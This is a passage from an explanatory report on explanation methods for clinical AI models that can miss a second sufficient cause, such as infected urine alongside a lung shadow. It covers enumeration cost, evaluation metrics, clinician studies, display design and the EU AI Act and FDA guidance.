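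| Findings that set off the alarm | Hide a set and repeat | Equation without terms for pairs | Pairwise Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, or infected urine | finds both | shows both | marks the pair |
| Fever with a shadow, or fever with infected urine | misses one | shows both | marks the pair |
| Cough with a shadow, or pain with infected urine | finds both | cannot fit | misses the alternative |

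### What a complete list costs

The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of cues. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening imagine a classifier that labels an image positive if at least half of its pixels are green. In an entirely green image, every selection of half the pixels is a minimal sufficient set. Similarly, if a hospital alarm required at least 10 abnormal results out of 20, a patient with 20 abnormal results would have 184,756 such sets. With 49 cues and a threshold of 24, there would be about 63 trillion. This is the maximum for 49 cues, because no minimal set can contain another.

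Readers don't need such a list, because "any 10 of these 20 results" gives the same information in six words. The number of sets is a problem for a program that must write each one out, but a complete explanation can still be short.

Finding a second sufficient set can also be hard. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening prove that, for image classifiers in general, deciding whether a candidate is a different explanation from a known one is as hard as deciding whether it is an explanation at all, so knowing the first set does not generally make the problem easier. But this is a worst-case result. If more evidence never lowers a model's score, hiding each cue of the first set in turn quickly shows whether a second set exists.

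Even a simple model such as a decision tree can have exponentially many sufficient sets of cues for a single patient, under the strict meaning of "sufficient". The cue-dropping method described earlier quickly finds one of them. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) examines how hard it is to list them all for decision trees and related diagrams. For a tree, a program can do this by first converting the tree into a simpler formula. The time this takes grows slightly faster than any fixed power of the combined size of the formula and the list. De Colnet and Marquis also show that a substantially faster method would settle a long-standing question in another branch of mathematics, which they take as evidence that such a method is unlikely.

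They suggest producing sets one at a time, so that the user can stop when satisfied. This suits someone who wants a convincing reason for an output, but it works poorly for the fictional patient's doctor, who would probably be satisfied by the shadow and stop there.

Listing everything is feasible when there are few cues or when the sets are small. The times below assume a model that can score 1,000 altered records a second:

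| Search | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of 10 cues | 1,024 | 1 second |
| Every combination of 20 cues | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Every combination of 49 cues | about 560 trillion | 18,000 years |
| Every single cue and pair among 300 cues | 45,150 | 45 seconds |
| Every group of three among 300 cues | about 4.5 million | 74 minutes |

The search in the fourth row would be enough for the fictional patient. It would find both infections under the original model, and both {fever, shadow} and {fever, urine} when the alarm also needs a fever. With 300 cues, Carter and colleagues' method would need the same 45,150 runs to find just its first set, because it tries removing each of the 300 cues, then each of the remaining 299, and so on. Testing every small set may therefore be a better use of the same computing time for a hospital record. It would also show that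 no other set of one or two cues was enough for the alarm.

### Evidence the model does not use

Even an exhaustive search of the model would miss the urine result if the model had never learned to use it. Explaining several models instead of one can widen the search, because models with similar accuracy often rely on different parts of the input, a pattern researchers call the Rashomon effect.

Beckh and Rüping (2025), in *When Sufficient is not Enough*, tried this on hospital discharge summaries. Their models assign diagnosis and procedure codes to each summary, and human experts had marked all the text that supported each code. They used an explanation method to find the words each model relied on, then combined the words from ten models that had the same design and training data but different random starting values. They did this for two groups of ten. The models in one group had also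 been trained on examples of marked evidence.

Recall is the share of the marked words that the method found, and precision is the share of the words it picked out that the experts had also marked:

| Training | Recall, best single model | Recall, ten models | Precision, best single model | Precision, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marked evidence | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| With marked evidence | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

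If the experts had marked ten words, the best model in the first row would find about six of them and pick out about nine words in total. Ten models together would find nearly nine of the ten, but pick out about 18 words. Some of the extra words were punctuation and common words such as "the". Others were valid evidence that the experts had missed, so the true precision is probably somewhat higher. Neither leaving out models that were unsure of the code nor combining the two groups clearly helped.

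The test used only 17 cases, and the results varied widely between them. Beckh and Rüping started with 44 completely marked cases and kept those with more than one passage of evidence. That is the right selection for studying omissions, but it leaves too few cases to estimate the improvement precisely.

Pooling cannot recover evidence that no model uses. In one case, the experts marked "glomus vagale tumor", but the models picked out only parts of related terms and never the word "tumor". That word appears in so many summaries that it probably does little to distinguish one code from another. Ten models from the hospital where urine results arrived too late would fail in the same way, because none of them could have learned to use those results. Models from different hospitals, or with different inputs, would be more likely to use evidence that the others miss.

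The experts also marked evidence for one code at a time, so higher recall means finding more of the text that supports one code, such as pneumonia. It doesn't directly measure how often a second disease is found. For the fictional patient, a method with higher recall might find the X-ray image, the written description and the cough but still miss the kidney.

### Testing whether a method misses a set

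A developer can test an explanation method by planting a second sufficient cue. They take records of patients who have a shadow and normal urine, and replace each urine result with another patient's result that shows infection. They then run the model with the shadow hidden to confirm that the urine result alone triggers the alarm. The method passes if it reports the urine result when both cues are present.

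The developer should also plant the urine result in records without a shadow. Suppose, hypothetically, that the method reports the urine result in 95 of 100 records without a shadow but in 50 of 100 records with one. The method can evidently detect the result, so most of the omissions in the second group come from redundancy. If it reported the result in 50 records of each group, something other than redundancy would be causing the omissions.

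The planted sets should sometimes share a cue. The method that hides a set and repeats would score perfectly on a test with two separate sets, but it misses the kidney infection when both sets contain the fever. White and colleagues' artificial images avoid this weakness because they include a shared square. Some altered records will also be unrealistic, for example if the urine shows an infection but the blood results do not.

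White and colleagues scored heat maps with a test that continues until every target has been found. It divides the image into 49 squares and checks them from brightest to dimmest on the map, counting a hit for each square with a target and a miss for each one without. If an image has two targets, one in the first square checked and one in the 20th, the score is 2 hits out of 20, or 0.10. A test that stopped at the brightest square would have given the same map a perfect score. By this measure, CLEAR *Image* scored an average of 27% better on X-rays than the methods they compared it with, including LIME.

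A newer measure with "redundancy" in its definition tests something else. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose ERI-R, which measures whether an explanation stays stable when two features carry the same information. The calculation takes the explanation of the full record, deletes the duplicate's score, and compares the rest with an explanation of a record in which the two features have been merged. If the average difference is Δ, then

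ERI-R = 1/(1 + Δ).

If an explanation gives the X-ray image a score of 0.85 and its written description 0, deleting the description's score leaves 0.85. The merged record also gives 0.85, so ERI-R is 1. If the explanation instead gives each of them 0.425, deleting one leaves 0.425, which is 0.425 less than the merged record's score, and ERI-R is about 0.70. ERI-R is therefore higher when one copy gets all the credit, which is reasonable for true duplicates.

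Sengupta and colleagues did not design ERI-R for findings from different diseases, and it would be the wrong test for the two infections. If a developer treated the urine finding as a duplicate of the shadow, an explanation that gave the shadow all the credit would score 1, and one that credited both infections would score 0.70. Sengupta and colleagues also warn that a stable explanation can be useless, since a method that gave every patient the same explanation would get the maximum score.

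The deletion test, a common test of heat maps, can mislead a developer who wants to find every sufficient set. It removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records the classifier's confidence. Developers usually treat a quick fall in confidence as a sign of a good map. In the ReX paper, Chockler and colleagues argue that this gives worse scores to maps that show several explanations, because confidence stays high until pixels are removed from the last intact sufficient set. A photograph of a starfish with four separate sufficient areas had a deletion score of 0.32, while a photograph of a bison with one had a score of 0.10. Lower scores are supposed to be better, but the starfish scored higher because the classifier had more ways to recognise it, not because its map was worse.

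The test can also favour the less informative of two maps of the same image. Suppose a classifier needs either patches A, B and C or patches D, E and F to assign a label. If a map ranks all of the first set above the second, the classifier loses the label only at the fourth deletion. If a map ranks A and D first, the classifier loses the label after two deletions, so this map scores better even though its two brightest patches do not form a sufficient set.

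This objection does not apply when each set has only one cue. Suppose the fictional patient's record has ten cues and the original model uses only the shadow and the urine. A ranking that puts both first stops the alarm at the second deletion. A ranking that puts the shadow first and the other nine in random order takes six deletions on average, so here the deletion test correctly penalises leaving out the urine.

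The insertion test is less useful for this purpose. It starts from a blank input and adds cues in order of rank, and a quick rise in the score counts as good. The shadow alone raises the patient's score to 0.95, so a ranking that puts the shadow first gets the same result whether the urine comes second or last.

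## Showing several causes to a clinician

A developer who has found every sufficient set still has to decide how many to show. Doctors in an emergency department have little time to read, and they could miss the infected urine in a list of 20 items just as they would if it were left out. How serious this problem is depends on how well people can use several explanations at once.

### An experiment with several explanations

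Shitole and colleagues tested this on 100 engineering students, 60 of whom took part in the main comparison. Each student saw ten photographs that a classifier had labelled. For each photograph, the student also saw two copies with different parts hidden, and had to choose which copy the classifier would give the original label more confidently. One group saw structured attention graphs with up to three sufficient groups of patches each. The other groups saw a single heat map for each photograph, made by one of two methods.

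| Explanation | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| Heat map (I-GOS) | 5.4 |
| Heat map (Grad-CAM) | 5.3 |

Guessing would give five correct answers. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the same research group, reports that accuracy rose from 57% without an explanation to 86% with the graph. Students did slightly worse with a heat map than with no explanation, perhaps because the map drew their attention to one region when others were also sufficient.

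The objection about overload was partly right, because students took 70% longer with the graph than with a heat map. With an earlier version of the graph, students took 140% longer than with no explanation and did no better, because they spent much of their time matching the hidden parts of a photograph to the patches in the graph. When the researchers added highlighting that did this matching, accuracy rose from 66% to 86% and response times fell by 30%.

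The other 40 students used reduced versions of the graph. Some saw only the sufficient groups, without the lower part of the graph, which shows what happens when patches are missing. They answered faster but scored significantly lower than students with the full graph. This suggests that a medical explanation may need to show how the output would change if a finding were absent, as well as list the sufficient sets.

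Students given the graph were also more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, while students given heat maps were about equally confident in both. The retrospective reports that in several of the group's studies, heat maps raised people's trust in a classifier without helping them predict its output. A hospital that chose a type of explanation by asking doctors which one they trusted could therefore easily choose an unhelpful one.

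The study leaves the medical question open because the students were predicting a classifier's output rather than treating a patient. The graph gave the classifier's confidence for partly hidden images, which is close to the answer they needed. A doctor could correctly predict that the fictional patient's alarm would still sound with a clear X-ray without knowing that the kidney needs draining. The students also didn't have patients waiting, as a doctor might. The photographs all had several sufficient groups, so the study does not show whether the extra reading time is worthwhile when there is only one.

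Even the limit of three groups could cause trouble in a hospital. The program chooses groups that overlap as little as possible, which works for photographs because it avoids showing three nearly identical patches. Suppose, as before, that the X-ray image, its written description, a billing code for pneumonia and the infected urine are each enough to trigger the alarm. These four groups don't overlap, so the rule doesn't favor any three of them. If the program chose three at random, it would omit the urine a quarter of the time.

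### Ways to word the explanation

The table shows the fictional patient's explanation rewritten using five design choices. None of the clinician studies described so far compared these wordings, so the support for each comes from reasoning and related experiments.

| Design choice | Explanation on the screen |
|---|---|
| One-cause explanation | Shadow on the X-ray. |
| Group cues by condition and treatment | Possible infected, blocked kidney (urgent drainage and antibiotics): infected urine. Possible pneumonia (antibiotics): shadow on the X-ray. |
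| Describe how the cues combine | The record contains a shadow on the X-ray and infected urine. Either would be enough for this alarm. |
| State whether the list is complete | Shadow on the X-ray; infected urine. No other finding or pair of findings in this record would set off the alarm without them. |
| Describe what the alarm would do | If the X-ray were clear, the score would still be 0.95. If the urine were normal, it would still be 0.95. |
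| Give each condition its own score | Pneumonia: 0.95 (shadow on the X-ray). Infected, blocked kidney: 0.95 (infected urine). |

Grouping by condition solves the problem of the duplicated pneumonia. The image, the written description and the billing code share one line, however many times the hospital recorded the pneumonia, and the urine has its own. Adding the treatments shows the doctor why there are two lines. But the model only scores "serious bacterial infection", so the headings have to come from a medical reference table, which someone has to keep up to date. Signs of infection in the urine can also come from a bladder infection that tablets would clear, or from a contaminated sample, so the word "possible" is important.

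A short description of how the cues combine shows whether the model needed both or only one, which a chart of Shapley values does not show. "Shadow or infected urine" could suggest that the model is unsure which one is present, so it is safer to state that both are present before explaining that either is enough. A hurried reader might also take "either would be enough" to mean that the second finding can be ignored. Adding the treatments makes it clear that both findings matter for treatment, even though either would have triggered the alarm.

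For the variant of the model that needs both infections, the explanation would be "the alarm needed both findings". This is accurate but could mislead a doctor in another way. Once the X-ray cleared, the score would fall to 0.10 and the alarm would stop, even though the kidney was still blocked. A doctor could mistake this for recovery, so this version should also include a phrase such as "both may need treatment".

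Doctors can better judge how much to infer from an omission if they know whether the method reports every cause. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a doctor decided against a worthwhile kidney scan because they wrongly believed that it did. Reading "this method reports one cause even if there are others" would correct that belief and lead the doctor to order the scan. General warnings may work less well in practice. A mild warning about computer marks made no difference in Kunar and Watson's experiment, and clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study still missed treatments after a notice that the model was deferring to them. A specific statement, such as "this method did not look for a second cause", at least gives the doctor something to act on.

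The statement must also make clear what the list covers. For the model that never learned to use urine results, "no other finding would set off the alarm" is true but dangerously misleading, because the list omits an abnormal urine result that is in the record. The explanation should add "this model does not use urine results", and preferably "the urine result is abnormal", which a separate program could find by checking each result against its normal range.

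Describing what the alarm would do without one of the findings resembles the part of the graph that helped the students. It also gives the doctor a reason to think about the urine, which the alarm alone does not. But deleting a finding from the record is different from treating the disease. A shadow can remain on an X-ray for weeks after antibiotics have cured the pneumonia, so the calculation cannot support the forecast "if the pneumonia were treated, the score would still be 0.95." The wording "if the X-ray were clear" describes what the program tested. The doctor can still learn from it that the alarm will not show whether the pneumonia treatment has worked, because the urine would keep the score at 0.95.

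Separate scores replace the broad label that caused the problem and show the doctor each condition by name. The scores must not be forced to add up to 1, because a high score for pneumonia would then lower the score for the kidney condition. Conditions that need different treatments should also have separate labels, even when they affect the same organ. A single "lung infection" score would already be high in a patient with bacterial pneumonia, so it could hide an invasive fungal infection, which doctors missed in some patients who died with COVID-19.

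Giving each condition its own score has larger drawbacks than changing the wording. A developer needs enough labelled examples of each condition, and an infected, blocked kidney is much rarer than serious bacterial infection in general. More scores also mean more false alarms. If ten scores each give a false alarm in 5% of healthy patients, independently of one another, the chance that a healthy patient gets at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Raising the thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss more infections. Clinicians might also overlook a condition that has no score, much as they missed more treatments when Jabbour and colleagues' program withheld a score.

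### When a short explanation is safe

These arguments suggest that an explanation can leave out a sufficient set only if the sets it shows already point to the same conditions and treatments. Under this rule, the program can shorten the explanation for a condition but can't omit the condition.

| Sufficient sets in the record | Can the explanation show only one? |
|---|---|
| X-ray image; written description of the same shadow | yes |
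| Shadow; infected urine | no |
| Fever and shadow; fever and infected urine | no |
| Two blood tests that indicate the same infection | yes, if neither result changes the choice of drug |

"The same treatment" has to mean the same drug or procedure, since two infections may need different antibiotics. If nobody knows whether two findings call for the same treatment, the explanation should show both. The most urgent condition should come first, in case the doctor reads only one line.

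The rule would rarely make an explanation longer. In the example of 1,000 patients, 20 of the 280 alarms involved both infections, so about 7% of explanations would grow to two lines. The share would be higher in a clinic like those in Tanzania, where more than a fifth of feverish patients had two or more diagnoses, though many of the additional illnesses there needed no treatment.

For the fictional patient, an explanation that follows the rule and combines several of the design choices might be:

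> Either of two findings would set off this alarm on its own, and both may need treatment. The infected urine may mean an infected, blocked kidney, which needs urgent drainage and antibiotics. The shadow on the X-ray may mean pneumonia, which needs antibiotics.

If the program stopped searching after finding the shadow, it has not ruled out a second condition, and the explanation should state this. The rule allows the explanation to vary with the reader's task. A nurse who only has to decide whether to call a doctor can safely see one reason, as long as the doctor then sees the rest. An engineer checking the model should see every set, including the duplicates, because a model that relies on a billing code may fail at a hospital that uses different codes.

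### Before or after the doctor's own judgement

Even a well-worded explanation could influence a doctor more if they see it before looking at the record. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested the effect of timing on 20 students with no experience of reading mammograms. Each student looked at 1,000 mammograms with the software's marks visible from the start, and 1,000 with the marks shown only after the student had given a first answer. A tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. The software marked the cancer in 60% of these, marked the wrong place in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%.

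| | Marks from the start | Marks after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the mark was right | 6% | 11% |

Searching first reduced misses without a significant increase in false alarms. The improvement came from mammograms in which the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was in the right place, searching first led students to miss about five more cancers in every 100, perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. These extra misses would matter more with more accurate software.

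The size of the improvement is uncertain because students reported only whether a mammogram contained a cancer, not where it was. A student who changed the answer to "cancer" because of a mark in the wrong place was still scored as correct if the image contained a cancer elsewhere. Students took about half a second to give the second answer, compared with 1.25 seconds for the first, which left little time for a new search. But if students had trusted wrong marks, they should also have raised more false alarms on healthy mammograms, and they did not. Location matters for the fictional patient because a doctor who correctly answers "serious infection" without locating it in the kidney will not drain the kidney.

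Kunar also tested marks that students could choose to see after their first answer, which they did on only 34% of the mammograms. They missed more cancers than when the marks were always visible (32% against 26%), although they raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%). Clinicians might likewise not read a second condition hidden behind a "show more" button. The students who used structured attention graphs also clicked on parts of the display, but the graph was already on the screen.

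Searching first has a possible drawback. Kunar describes a proposal by Du-Crow and colleagues that readers search less carefully if they know software will check the image afterwards. In their eye-tracking study, readers looked at less of the image before seeing the marks than they did when there was no software. Kunar's students who searched first still found more cancers than those who saw the marks immediately, but Kunar did not compare them with students who had no marks.

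In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to each diagnose skin conditions from 12 photographs. Some physicians answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion. Others saw the suggestion before answering, then reconsidered their answer once the suggestion had disappeared. After both rounds, the order made no significant difference to accuracy.

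The order may have affected how much physicians deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues counted a physician as deferential if the AI had also correctly diagnosed every photograph the physician got right. With explanations written by a language model, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. But the study divided its physicians among eight combinations of explanation and order, so each combination had about 19 people, and the difference amounts to roughly four physicians.

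The measure also counts some independent physicians as deferential. Without AI, physicians got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right. At that rate, if the AI misdiagnosed two photographs, a physician who ignored it completely would have about a 78% chance of misdiagnosing both and being counted as deferential. The finding that wrong suggestions barely reduced physicians' accuracy is also hard to interpret, because accuracy could not have fallen much further.

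Physicians in the same study improved most when they saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and least with written explanations. The gap was about eight percentage points and could have been due to chance. Other studies point in different directions:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone.

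- *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) found that explanations increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but not significantly their accuracy.

- Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, showed chest X-rays to 69 physicians. When the AI was right, physicians were right 64% of the time with its diagnosis alone, 65% with a heat map and about 70% with example images of the same diagnosis. When it was wrong, they were right about a quarter of the time with any of the three.

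A developer could take this as a reason to show no explanation. For the fictional patient, no explanation would be better than a one-cause explanation that the doctor mistakes for a complete one, because the alarm alone left the chance of a kidney infection at 36%, high enough to justify a scan. But these studies can't show whether explanations help or hinder the search for a second disease, because Solomon and colleagues asked for the "most important clinical finding" and the skin studies gave each image one correct diagnosis.

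*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article about a study by Xu and colleagues, describes a design that suits this problem better. The doctor first gives a possible diagnosis, and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. If the fictional patient's doctor wrote "pneumonia", the screen would show the infected urine and the possible blocked kidney. This shows the doctor the missing condition without repeating what the doctor already knows.

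Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians a short explanation in routine cases and more evidence when their diagnosis differs from the AI's. That would fail here because the doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia agrees with an alarm for serious bacterial infection, so the program would give a short explanation for a patient who needs the longer one. The program should instead compare the doctor's list with every condition that the sufficient sets point to, and add whatever is missing.

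In an emergency, the system should sound the alarm immediately and delay only the explanation. Even a short delay is a problem if the doctor is busy elsewhere, so the explanation should appear after a fixed time whether or not the doctor has written anything.

### What the law requires

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor American guidance on decision support software requires an explanation to list every sufficient set. The Act's right to an explanation covers the AI system's role in a decision and "the main elements of the decision taken", which need not include every reason for the system's output. Other provisions could require a developer to warn hospitals that an explanation method may show only one of several causes.

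Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Under Article 13, developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them, such as hospitals) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but this requirement does not cover the explanation of each patient's score.

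The manual must also cover the system's limitations and any foreseeable circumstances that could create health risks. A developer who knows that the explanation method stops at one sufficient set should be able to foresee that a doctor might take the explanation as complete. On that reading, Article 13 requires a warning in the manual, though not a better explanation on the screen. The article does not mention redundant evidence, so a court or regulator could read it more narrowly.

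Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This gives a hospital another argument for asking whether an explanation is complete. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and a developer could argue that training doctors satisfies it without changing the display.

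Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it would do little for the fictional patient. The hospital would have to explain the model's role and the main elements of the decision. The model raised the alarm, and the decision to treat pneumonia rested mainly on the shadow, so the hospital could probably explain both without mentioning the urine. The request would also come after the decision, when the kidney might already be damaged. And the right covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. It might therefore cover a model that decides which patients doctors see first, but not every diagnostic model that counts as a medical device.

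The main duties for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An article in the National Law Review lists medical devices among those products. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026.

For medical devices, the duties could also become narrower before they take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows the European Commission to limit specific requirements where product safety law already gives at least equivalent protection. These could include Articles 13 and 14. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit and for which products. If it decides that the rules for medical devices already cover transparency, those rules will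 determine whether a manual must warn about explanations that show only one cause.

In the United States, some decision support software does not count as a medical device under a 2016 law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives its final guidance on this law in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one of the four criteria for the exemption is that professionals can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

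That criterion does not specify whether the basis means one sufficient set or all of them. An explanation that reports only the shadow gives a basis for the alarm that the doctor can check on the X-ray, but the doctor can't independently review a reason that the screen leaves out. According to an article from the law firm Katten in the National Law Review, the guidance calls for relevant information about the patient, including what is known and unknown. A sentence such as "this method did not look for a second cause" would fit that description.

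Under the guidance, the FDA now also will not enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. "Give antibiotics for pneumonia" is appropriate for the fictional patient, but it leaves the kidney blocked. A developer relying on this policy would have to consider whether a recommendation that treats only one of two infections is clinically appropriate.

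The fictional patient's model would probably not qualify for the exemption anyway. The CITI Program, which provides research training, says that analysing images makes software more likely to count as a device, and this model uses an X-ray. A version that used only the radiologist's written description might avoid that problem, but the urgency of the doctor's decision would still count against it. The FDA also considers whether a decision is time-critical, according to a separate article in the National Law Review, and an infected, blocked kidney can need draining within hours.
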